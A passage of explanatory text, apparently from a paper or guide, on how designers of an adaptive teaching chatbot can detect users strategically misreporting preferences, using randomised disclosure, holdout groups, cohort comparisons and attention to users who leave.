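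This check misses people who tell the same lie both times. To detect them, the designer can tell a random half of users that their answers will affect what they see, and tell the other half, truthfully, that theirs won't. If type B users report 0.45 for z on average when told their answers matter, and 0.5 when told they don't, the difference is probably strategic. If individual reports typically vary by about 0.2, the designer needs about 250 type B users in each half to detect this gap reliably. The comparison works only if people believe what the designer tells them.

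The designer can keep a random group of users, the holdout, on a version that doesn't adapt to anyone. Later, both the holdout and ordinary users choose from the same menu. If 80% of ordinary users pick proofs, compared with 70% of the holdout, the adaptive version has probably changed either people's tastes or the way they express them. With 500 people in the holdout, this difference is uncertain by about four percentage points.

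Using the same menu matters because people react to the algorithm as well as to the content. Cen and colleagues warn that users may click more under a new algorithm because they dislike its suggestions and are trying to correct them. People in holdouts may also get worse service for as long as the test lasts.

**Early and late cohorts.** The designer can compare people who joined in January with people who joined in June, first on the same date and then after the same number of lessons. If both cohorts change in the same way as they gain experience, the cause is probably learning or the algorithm's influence, and a holdout can help separate the two. If both change on the same date, the cause is more likely to be something outside the app, such as an exam. If the cohorts differ in their first lesson, this suggests that different people are joining or that newcomers have heard how to steer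 the algorithm.

Cohort comparisons must include people who left. If the chatbot always uses proofs and two-thirds of type B users leave, type A's share of the remaining users rises from 70% to 87.5%, even though nobody's tastes have changed. An algorithm that learns only from those who stay would treat this increase as evidence that proofs were the right choice.
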